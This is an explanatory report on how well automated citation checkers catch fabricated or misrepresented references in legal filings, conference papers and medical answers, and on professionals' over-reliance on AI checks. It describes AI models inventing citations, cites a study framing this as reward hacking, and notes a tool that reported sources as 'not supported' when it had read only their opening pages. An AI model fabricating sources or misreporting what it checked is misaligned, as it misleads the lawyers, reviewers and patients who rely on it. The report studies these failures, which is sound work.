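| Count as valid | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Count as an error | 98.7% | 14.0% | 13% |

A seller could truthfully advertise the 99.2% even though the tool failed to flag nearly a fifth of the errors. The first two rows have the same precision because the flags are the same.

It is best for readers to keep the third group ("could not verify") separate and look through it. In the example with 1,000 references, it would contain about 87 good references and only about three fabricated ones, but those three are nearly all of the fabrications that bibtex-updater didn't flag. A report that shows "could not verify" in the same green as "verified" makes those three easy to miss.

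A tool can also abstain so often that it is useless. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be newer than its training data. The model's false-positive rate on papers from 2024 and 2025 fell from 75.9% to zero, but it gave no verdict on 94% of those entries and on 53% of a sample of older ones. Any accuracy figure that leaves out abstentions should therefore appear with the share of citations that got a verdict. A missing verdict may also have nothing to do with the reference itself. In another part of the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 gave no verdict on 180 entries because requests failed.

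When many citations are unverifiable, how they are counted can change a study's main result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations written by language models and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. It classed legal citations that CourtListener couldn't match as unverifiable, which is sensible given the gaps in that database. The share of fabrications is 43% if all the unverifiable citations are real, 66% if they are excluded, and 78% if they are all fake.

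Some checkers suggest a replacement for a bad citation, and they also need to be able to suggest none. Tong and colleagues collected 171 faulty citations that nobody could trace to one real source. GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary web search flagged the citation and offered no replacement in 31% of these cases, and the researchers' own system did so in 92%. In the remaining cases, the tool either accepted the bad citation or proposed a source without good grounds, which could replace one error with another.

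### Which tool is best depends on what counts as an error

In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work is real, but the entry names the wrong conference, presents a preprint as a published paper, leaves out some of the authors, or gives a preprint the wrong venue and year. A reader could still find the work. These types make up 139 of the 519 faulty entries in the held-out set.

Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers and settings under three definitions. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect verdicts on both good and bad entries. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

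| Checker | The four types count as errors | The four types left out | Flags on the four types count as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Bibtex-updater | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

The cascade ranks first under two definitions and bibtex-updater under the third. The cascade flags 99.3% of the inaccurate references to real works and bibtex-updater flags 59.7%, so the cascade loses more when the third definition counts those flags as mistakes. That definition is harsh, since the flagged entries do contain errors, but it suits an editor who only wants to know which references are invented. Even the milder second definition changes the rank of 12 of the 20.

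Researchers and conferences disagree about which citation errors count as hallucinations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated details, so one that only omits authors doesn't count. Kim and colleagues report that the machine-learning conference ICML doesn't count wrong venues or swapped author lists, while ICLR, another machine-learning conference, counts "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".

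Lawyers face the same choice with pincites. When comparing products, a firm that wants to avoid citing invented cases can reasonably ignore wrong page numbers, but a firm that wants to file a polished brief can't.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Whether a warning is worth following up depends on what each mistake costs. It makes sense to check a flag if

precision × cost of a missed error > cost of checking the flag

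Checking a flag costs a law firm about $33 if it takes a lawyer five minutes at $400 an hour. At 4% precision, the lawyer checks 25 flags for each real error, which costs about $830. In Lewis v. Eagle County, the fine and costs came to $28,000. If even one in 20 missed errors led to an order like that, the average miss would cost $1,400, before counting the harm to the client. A firm should therefore accept many false alarms in return for higher recall, as long as its lawyers keep reading the warnings. But a tool that flags half the citations in a brief saves little time compared with opening them all.

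Missed fakes and false alarms both do more harm in a court. A false precedent that gets past the clerk may end up in a ruling. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it, and quote a court that called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources". A false alarm that leaves the clerk's office becomes an accusation against the filer. A person without a lawyer who cited a real decision by its Westlaw number may be unable to prove it exists, and some agents in the Princeton test often flagged such citations by mistake. A court can use a sensitive tool for its own screening, but someone should look up a flagged citation in a full database before a judge orders anyone to explain it.

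For a conference, the main difficulty is volume. Kim and colleagues estimate that 10,000 submissions with 50 references each contain half a million references. A false-positive rate of 0.037 would produce about 18,500 false flags, and reviewers spending five minutes on each would need more than 1,500 hours to clear them. A fabricated reference in a paper usually does less harm than a false precedent in a ruling, while a wrongful rejection can delay publication by months. A conference therefore needs a low false-positive rate more than it needs to catch every error. Kim and colleagues advise against automatic rejection. They recommend showing authors which databases the tool searched and letting them clear a flag by supplying a working identifier.

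The false alarms would also be more common for some papers than others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false-positive rate was 0.44 for real papers from ICML and 0.09 for those from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, because the ICML entries have no DOIs. The rate was highest for recent work, with 15 of the 18 checkers flagging all 35 real preprints from February 2026.

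## Checking references in science and statements in medicine

Scientific reference checks depend heavily on identifiers, so papers without DOIs trigger many false alarms. A publisher registers an article's DOI with an agency such as Crossref, and anyone can then look it up for free, whereas only subscribers can look up a Westlaw number. Software can therefore easily check that a scientific source exists, but it often can't read the source because many journals charge for access. CourtListener, by contrast, often has a decision's text but not its citation number.

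### From a reference to a record

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for physics references, a different tool from LawDroid's CiteCheck AI. The checker splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large indexes of scholarly work. If none of them has a close match for the title, it can try a web search. A language model then compares the reference with the best record and scores the match from 0 to 10. A high score means the reference is exact, a middle score means the paper is real but some details are wrong, and a low score means no such paper seems to exist.

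The dataset has 982 references, about a third of them left intact. GPT-4o-mini altered details in another third and turned the rest into invented papers. On the part kept for testing, the checker chose the right category 88.9% of the time, about six percentage points more than the best general model.

A fabricated reference may include a real preprint number that belongs to another paper, so a program that only tests whether the link opens would accept it. Khajavi and colleagues' checker sends such mismatches to a second model for review.

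This method suits physics because 85% of the references lead to arXiv, a free preprint server. Only 46% of the valid entries in Kim and colleagues' machine-learning benchmark have a DOI.

### The audit of NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, ran its reference checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists 100 citations that someone at the company had confirmed as hallucinated. They come from 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned, although the introduction gives 51. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) also gives 53, but it uses GPTZero's data, so its count isn't independent. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

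Some errors are obvious. One reference credits a paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", another to "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have preprint numbers that end in "XXXX". In a subtler case, the paper is real but all its listed authors are invented. One paper accounts for at least 13 of the 100 citations, which fits İlter's finding that fabrications cluster.

GPTZero counts errors that language models often make and people rarely do, such as a paraphrased title or an added co-author, but not misspellings or dead links. A "hallucinated" citation in this audit can therefore refer to a real paper. After publication, one team said its reference was wrong and named the paper it had meant to cite.

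The NeurIPS board similarly told Fortune that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the citation (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). That explanation is plausible for one garbled reference but much less plausible for 13.

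The audit is good evidence that reviewers miss fabricated references. The 53 papers are probably an undercount, because GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of hallucinated citations it says it found, and it didn't scan the other 449 papers. The audit is weaker evidence about how well GPTZero's tool works. The company says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations and has a higher false-positive rate than false-negative rate. According to Goldman, the company also says the tool is more than 99% accurate. These claims can't all be literally true of the same results, because a tool that misses 1% of bad citations and wrongly flags more than 1% of good ones is less than 99% accurate, whatever share of the citations is bad.

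### GhostCite's 2.2 million citations

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked a much larger collection, 2,199,409 citations from 56,381 papers that eight AI and computer-security conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Its program searched for each title in DBLP (a computer-science bibliography), Google Scholar and then the web. It flagged a citation if the best match fell below 90% similarity, which is roughly a difference of one or two words in a long title.

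After the researchers had removed errors from text extraction, 2,530 flags remained. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand.

| What the flagged citation turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real publication, correctly cited | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| A website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| Untraceable | 603 | 23.8% |
| A real publication with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

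Only the last two groups, 739 citations in all, count as invalid. The program wrongly flagged just 0.08% of the good citations, a far lower rate than any checker achieved on HALLMARK. But seven in ten of its flags were false, because only about one citation in 3,000 was known to be invalid.

The program raised so few false alarms partly because it compares only titles. It therefore accepts a real title with invented authors, which GPTZero would count as a hallucination. To look for misses, the researchers examined 400 citations that the program had accepted and found no invalid ones. But if none of 400 random items is bad, the true share could still be as high as about 0.75%. In a set of 2.2 million citations, that would be more than 16,000, over 20 times as many as the study found.

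On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. AI tools are the most likely explanation for the rise, but they can't explain every case. A paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cited a paper called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings don't include it. If human error accounted for all of the earlier average and AI for all of the increase, AI would be responsible for about 45% of the affected papers in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because people were already writing with chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

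Xu and colleagues also asked 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 to judge 100 references from the archive, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing, even with web search turned on. One model, ERNIE, rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The references may have been unusually hard, since real papers that look fake and fakes that look real would produce such low accuracy. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on a chatbot alone to check whether a reference is genuine.

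In another of their tests, the models had to produce references themselves. The share they invented rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Indexes are also most likely to lack real papers from recent months, so a checker's databases help least with recent references, where checking is most needed.

### How conferences screened submissions

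ICLR used automated screening to reject papers. It had already announced that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics and that it would not act solely on the output of detection tools, because the tools can be wrong.

ICLR (2026) describes the process in a retrospective on that year's reviews. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions. Software extracted the references and compared them with several bibliographic databases and a web search. The organisers write that this check had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references in which the authors had translated a foreign title into English. CiteCheck AI made a similar mistake with "U.S. Dep't of Justice", treating a different form of the same name as a different source.

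An area chair, a senior academic who oversees a group of submissions, checked the flagged references first. The program chairs then rechecked all of them, so at least three people examined each affected paper. If they confirmed that a reference was hallucinated, the conference rejected the paper without further review (a "desk rejection"), though its authors could appeal.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions that year, or 4%, but this total covers every kind of violation. The organisers say only that hallucinated references "partially" explain the high number. They don't report how many papers the software flagged or how many flags the chairs confirmed, so nobody can calculate the tool's precision from their account. Still, the account shows that a large conference can use a checker that raises many false alarms if it is willing to have people review the flags.

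ACL, the main conference on language processing, checked much later. While preparing the final versions of accepted papers for 2026, it found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Software flagged the papers and senior organisers confirmed the problem. The chairs rejected them, even though some authors had probably made travel plans, and the association later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. An earlier check, or one that authors could run themselves before submitting, would have spared many of them this.

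Reviewers rarely check references unprompted. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 76.7% of the reviewers didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of the authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 reviewers, who generally treated citations as a low priority and chose a few to look up. The researchers also read the reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only ICLR's encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports the claim.

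### Does the paper support the claim?

Fang and colleagues give an example of a misleading citation that no existence check would catch, because the source is real and its details are easy to cite correctly. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotic drugs. It didn't cover people who take opioids at home, but other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter was limited to hospital patients.

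*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool built to help peer reviewers find such problems. The tool finds each sentence with a citation, checks the reference in three indexes, and tries to download the cited paper. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reads the paper, picks out the relevant passages and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information. The reviewer sees the passages beside the manuscript and can check the verdict. The median run took 11 minutes.

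The researchers tested the tool on 145 pairs of a citing sentence and a cited source, taken from eight real manuscripts. One annotator judged the pairs without seeing the tool's verdicts, which matched the annotator's on 71% of the pairs.

That figure is hard to interpret. Most of the disagreements were mild. In 25 cases, the annotator chose "supported" and the tool chose "partially supported". Counting those as agreement would raise the figure to about 88%. But the annotator had apparently marked 118 of the 145 pairs as supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 81%. The test therefore helps to show how often the tool underrates good citations, but it contains too few bad ones to show how often the tool detects them.

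A separate dataset of biomedical citations, some with genuine errors, is more informative on that point. From the same set of verdicts, the researchers calculated the tool's accuracy as 72% when they counted "partially supported" as support and 32% when they counted it as "not enough information". Many errors in the dataset are exaggerations or oversimplifications, for which "partially supported" may well be the most useful answer for a reviewer.

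The tool also often misses the right passage when it searches a whole paper. Its top three passages included the relevant evidence for 68% of claims in that case, compared with 98% when it searched only an abstract. In a test on 100 of the biomedical citations, GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort judged 73% correctly when given the right passages and 64% when given the top three picked by the tool's earlier stages.

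The largest limit is access. The researchers looked for the full text of 992 references from 23 papers.

| Field | References | Full text found |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 275 | 86% |
| Physics | 119 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 140 | 52% |
| Biomedicine | 458 | 35% |
| All | 992 | 57.6% |

Of the 421 papers the tool couldn't get, 231 had no free copy. It missed free copies of another 113, and the remaining 77 lacked identifiers. About 7% of the files it downloaded were the wrong paper. A university library subscription would help a person get the paywalled papers, but Mocan and colleagues point out that copyright agreements often restrict what software may do with them.

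Paywalls can also cause false accusations. Some reviewers who tried the tool noticed that it had retrieved only the free opening pages of an article and then reported "not supported". It should have reported that it couldn't read the source.

### Medical answers and the sources they cite

Biomedicine had the lowest share of available texts, and it is also the field where a misdescribed source can most directly harm someone. Many medical chatbots cite web pages, which are easier to open. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the cited pages support the chatbots' answers. *Nature Communications* published a later version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in 2025.

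The researchers took 400 pages each from Mayo Clinic (written for patients), UpToDate (written for doctors) and the Reddit forum AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote a question about each page, and in January 2024 the researchers collected answers with sources from five models. GPT-4 then split every answer into single statements and compared each statement with each source in the answer. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it.

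| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated broken links, but about 30% of the statements still had no support, partly because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. Nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions had full support, compared with about 30% of its answers to the more open-ended questions from Reddit.

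These results depend on GPT-4's judgement of whether a source supports a statement, so the researchers compared its judgements with those of three American doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. On average, two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0%.

Compared with each doctor separately, the tool did as well as a fourth doctor might have. It matched them on 85%, 88% and 81% of the pairs, an average of about 85%. This comparison is fairer than one with the majority of the three, which is more stable than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with. The tool's agreement with the majority therefore doesn't show that it was better than a doctor. The agreement may also be somewhat inflated, because the paper describes the doctors as scoring whether the tool's decision was correct, which suggests that they could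 see it.

The doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the tool had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 of them were. Such high precision is easier to reach when about 30% of statements are faulty than in a carefully edited guideline, where fewer are.

*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 14,274 pairs of biomedical claims and articles. The leading models, including GPT-5, averaged 72% to 74% accuracy in labelling each pair "support", "contradict" or "not enough information". Two small models the researchers trained for this task scored about 73%. A hospital or journal could run models of that size cheaply on many documents.

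The answer keys may partly limit the scores. One claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress, but the source discussed only two. The model chose partial agreement, while the key had "not enough information". Either answer is defensible, although a doctor choosing one of the other two treatments would want to know that the source doesn't mention it.

People also disagree more when they have finer categories to choose from. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 claims on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating for each claim. Their original ratings matched the consensus on 54, 57 and 69 claims. When the researchers merged the scale into three categories, the matches rose to 73, 75 and 78. A panel of AI models matched the consensus more often than any of the annotators did, on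 74 claims with five categories and 87 with three. But the researchers had sampled only claims that had passed a filter for agreement among those models, which probably favoured the panel. The annotators and the models all worked from titles and abstracts, which may omit a restriction such as "hospital patients only".

Jin and colleagues then ran their model on recent clinical practice guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition. They checked 100 flagged citations by hand and found that a significant proportion did misrepresent the source, many of them on the effects of treatments. An error in a guideline can reach far more patients than one in a chatbot's answer. The researchers also found that the newer GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but hallucinated at a similar rate.

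A statement can be supported by its source and still be bad advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a statement from whether it suits the reader's situation, which depends on the type of study, its date and the patients it covered. A trial in healthy adults may fully support the statement that a drug is safe and still be a poor guide for a pregnant woman with kidney disease. SourceCheckup doesn't test whether a source suits the reader's situation, just as checking a case's holding doesn't show whether the case is still good law.

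### Clinical notes and the patient's record

A doctor's note makes claims about one person, so a checker has to compare it with that patient's record, not published research. None of the agreement figures above measures this task. Although patient records differ from published research as sources, the method can be similar. The checker can split the note into single statements, search the record for relevant passages, and judge each statement.

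Suppose a patient's note reads "No known drug allergies." The record contains a 2019 entry about a rash after penicillin and several later notes with "no known allergies", perhaps because doctors copied the line from one visit to the next. A checker that looks only for supporting evidence will find plenty. To be useful, it also has to search for contrary evidence and give one specific entry more weight than several copied ones.

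A statement that a patient takes warfarin may have been true in March but false since June, when another doctor stopped the drug, so the checker needs the date of each entry. If the patient first mentioned a pain during the visit, the record can't confirm it, and "not found" is the expected result. If software drafted the note from a recording, the checker can look in the transcript instead, but the transcript won't include a penicillin rash that the patient forgot to mention.

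Checking statements also can't reveal what the note leaves out. If the patient reported chest pain and the note omits it, every sentence in the note may still be correct. To find omissions, a checker would also have to list the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Deciding which facts are important takes medical judgement, and doctors may well disagree.

A hospital choosing note-writing software should ask the maker for separate figures on invented statements, contradictions with the record, and omissions. It should also ask how often doctors agreed with one another on the same notes. A checker that matched doctors on 88% of statements, as SourceCheckup did with published sources, would still disagree with them on three or four statements in a note of 30.

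### Law, science and medicine compared

| | Law | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete collection of sources? | No. Free databases lack many citation numbers, and paid ones lack some decisions | Nearly complete for articles with identifiers, but many full texts are behind paywalls | No. Research has the same paywalls, and a hospital's record omits conversations and often care given elsewhere |
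| Do experts agree on support? | Usually on clear errors, much less on loose paraphrases | Unclear. Ref Verifier's manuscripts had one annotator | Doctors agreed on 85% of yes-or-no judgements. Agreement is lower on finer scales |
| Who could notice an error before it does harm? | The opposing lawyer, the clerk and the judge | Reviewers, who often don't look | The clinician, or only the patient if the answer comes from a chatbot |

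The agreement figures in the second row can't be used to rank the three fields, because the researchers used different scales and materials. They do suggest that experts in all three mostly agree about sources that plainly support or contradict a claim, but disagree about partial support. A checker in any of these fields should therefore have a separate category for partial support, and buyers should be suspicious of a single accuracy figure if the maker doesn't explain how it counted those cases.

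The fields differ most in the last row. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to find a false citation and usually has a chance to do so before the judge rules, though this protection fails when the other side is also careless or has no lawyer. Science has no close equivalent. A reviewer gains little from looking up 50 references, and the misuse of the 1980 letter spread for decades. But a bad scientific reference usually does its damage slowly, which leaves time for a correction.

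A doctor may act on a note within minutes, and the next doctor may copy it without rereading the record. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug may be the only person who sees the answer. False alarms are a nuisance in medicine too, but a missed error is more dangerous because no one is likely to catch it later.

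## How professionals come to over-rely on AI checks

A doctor or lawyer may be the last person who could catch an error, but may stop looking once software has checked the document. Over-reliance means trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants. A lawyer who looks up citations in a nearly complete database can reasonably assume that the cases it finds are real. Also assuming that those cases support the brief is over-reliance, even if the brief turns out to have no errors.

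A lawyer who over-relies on a checker may delete a good citation after a false alarm, or leave a bad one in place because the checker didn't flag it. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because a warning at least gives the lawyer a reason to look up the case.

People over-rely on a tool for at least four reasons: automation bias, a false belief about what it checks, lack of time, and the assumption that a colleague has already checked. Court records contain examples of each but can't show how common each is, partly because the explanations come from lawyers who would rather admit to a misunderstanding than to carelessness.

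### Automation bias in Noland v. Land of the Free

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer told the court that he wrote the first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He didn't read the enhanced briefs before he filed them. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake.

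Most of the cited cases exist, so a check that only confirmed they were real would have passed them. For example, the brief quoted Schimmel v. Levin on repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but that decision never mentions summary judgment. A program that searched each opinion for the quoted words would probably have caught nearly all the fakes.

The opinion doesn't describe what the other platforms reported. They may have missed the errors, or the lawyer may have ignored their warnings, but in both cases he used their check in place of his own reading.

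Some people without lawyers also check AI legal advice by comparing answers from several models. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users of legal advice they had received from AI. A minority had compared models in this way. Most didn't mention any checking, though some of them may have checked without saying so. Comparing models is better than not checking, but models often make the same mistakes.

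### False beliefs about what a tool checks

In August 2026, a lawyer defending the insurer State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit admitted that seven cases cited across eight filings didn't exist. She had used Irys, an AI platform for lawyers. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, she thought Irys was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". She later told the court she was mistaken.

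Her trust would have been more reasonable if those beliefs had been true. Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes a case search that uses CourtListener and a separate Cite Check function. The company also markets the product as an alternative to Westlaw. It isn't clear which functions were available to the lawyer or which she used, and the account rests on the lawyers' own filings, not on a court's findings. Still, a product that offers checking as a separate step should make clear when nobody has run it.

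A lawyer in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota case, said he had given an AI program published cases that he had researched himself, and expected it to write a brief citing them. The brief cited cases that don't exist.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes the more basic mistake of treating a text generator as a database of verified law. Most lawyers have probably heard by now that chatbots invent cases. But the State Farm lawyer was mistaken about a product built for lawyers, so a general warning about chatbots might not have helped her.

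### Lack of time

Liu and colleagues cite three court cases, including Kaur v. Desso in New York, in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not carefully checking AI-generated citations. They expect this time pressure to grow. If AI makes drafting cheaper, lawyers and litigants will probably file more documents, so the total amount of checking could rise even if each document has fewer errors.

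Haste can be hard to separate from other causes. In *Gittermeier v. Liberty* (2025), a Missouri case, a lawyer blamed false citations on poor eyesight and a rush to meet a deadline. One cited case did not exist. The court noted that another was cited in the format for published Missouri appellate decisions, although the real case was an unpublished federal decision with a Westlaw number. Misreading a digit wouldn't explain this. The available part of the record doesn't include an admission of AI use, so the case is evidence of haste but not necessarily of over-reliance on AI.

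Time pressure also makes other false beliefs more attractive. Opening 30 cases at ten minutes each takes five hours, so a lawyer with two hours left has a strong motive to believe an AI report that shows no errors.

### The assumption that a colleague has checked

Lacey v. State Farm was a separate dispute in which the lawyers suing the insurer made the errors. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, the other firm on the case. K&L Gates put the research into the brief without knowing or asking whether AI had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, according to the sanctions order from the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area (C.D. Cal. 2025). About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

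Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute, couldn't confirm two of the cited authorities and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, K&L Gates sent a new version without those two citations. An associate assured him that the citations had been "addressed and updated", but about half a dozen AI errors remained. The lawyers had treated two warnings as a complete list of the errors. Users of AI checkers make the same mistake when they fix only what the checker flags and assume the rest is sound.

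The Ellis George lawyer said he used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, according to the ABA Journal. Two of these are professional legal products, but the sanctions order doesn't specify which tool produced which errors.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at Britain's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a child, and cited a nonexistent case, R v J, three times in the written record. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later without catching the error, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The child's lawyers received the record in October and found the error.

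The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, R v JTB. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judges didn't explain where the citation came from. The Guardian reported that it understood the source to be an AI answer to an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). The chief prosecutor may have assumed the case was real, or may never have considered the citation.

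An earlier CPS case shows more clearly how this happens. In June 2025, the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities in an extradition appeal, and a junior barrister reused both in a further document, according to the Law Gazette. The errors went unnoticed when the court decided whether the appeal could go ahead, and were found only before the hearing in February 2026. The CPS blamed inadequate verification by a reviewing lawyer, the AI Incident Database reports. Each time someone reuses a citation without reading the case, it looks more trustworthy to the next person.

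### Trials with law students

These cases show how over-reliance can happen, but estimating its effect requires comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned 60 law students to complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

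Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a larger trial with 127 students, described in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Each student did six tasks, using either OpenAI's o1-preview, the legal research assistant Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, but work done with Vincent contained about as many as work done without AI.

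The result for Vincent suggests that a research assistant connected to legal sources doesn't necessarily add errors, even if its users sometimes trust it too much. However, the students were not practising lawyers with clients and deadlines, and newer systems have replaced both tools. Neither trial tested a citation checker, so the trials don't show how students would react to a clean report or a false warning.

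*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Finding a fabrication may make people more careful, but students who check more often will also find more fabrications, and people may exaggerate how much they check.

Some professionals distrust AI from the start. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. Such lawyers might not use a checker, but if they did, it could help them without making them careless.

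### Trials with clinicians

Medicine has more direct evidence about wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan. The researchers made all of the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
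|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group misread most of the scans for which the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done alone. Some of the 12 scans may also have been harder than the rest.

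*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased predictions alone.

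These figures should not be applied to lawyers. A radiologist has to interpret an image and can't look up the right answer, but a lawyer can open the cited case and often settle the question in minutes. The clinicians also saw a specific wrong answer, whereas a checker that misses an error may show nothing. Still, the trials show that trained professionals can do worse with bad advice than with none, and they give some reason to doubt that experience or an explanation is enough to prevent this.

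### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers avoid over-reliance by checking everything, AI may not save them any time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this is often the case. The argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI has no grasp of whether its statements are true.
2. It is opaque, so a lawyer can't see how it reached an answer.
3. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce.
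4. They must therefore verify all of the AI's output.
5. The more they rely on AI, the more costly its mistakes become, so the need to verify grows along with the time saved.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts. Above the Law quotes a stronger conclusion from the paper itself, that AI's net value to legal practice is "grossly overestimated".

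The first step, that AI has no grasp of truth, doesn't by itself show that people need to check its work. A calculator has no grasp of truth either, but people don't check its sums by hand because it almost never gets them wrong. The argument therefore depends on AI's error rate. Yuvaraj cites the Stanford study, which found rates of 17% to 33% in AI research assistants. In a reply in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that such studies are out of date and that tools now retrieve real documents and validate citations. A commenter answers that retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucinations. Both are right, but neither gives an error rate for current tools, which would help settle the matter.

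A model's opacity matters less for citations than for other kinds of output. A lawyer can check whether a case supports the brief without knowing how the model found it. Checking that the model hasn't left out a better case is much harder, and the commenter on Slaw stresses this as part of the burden.

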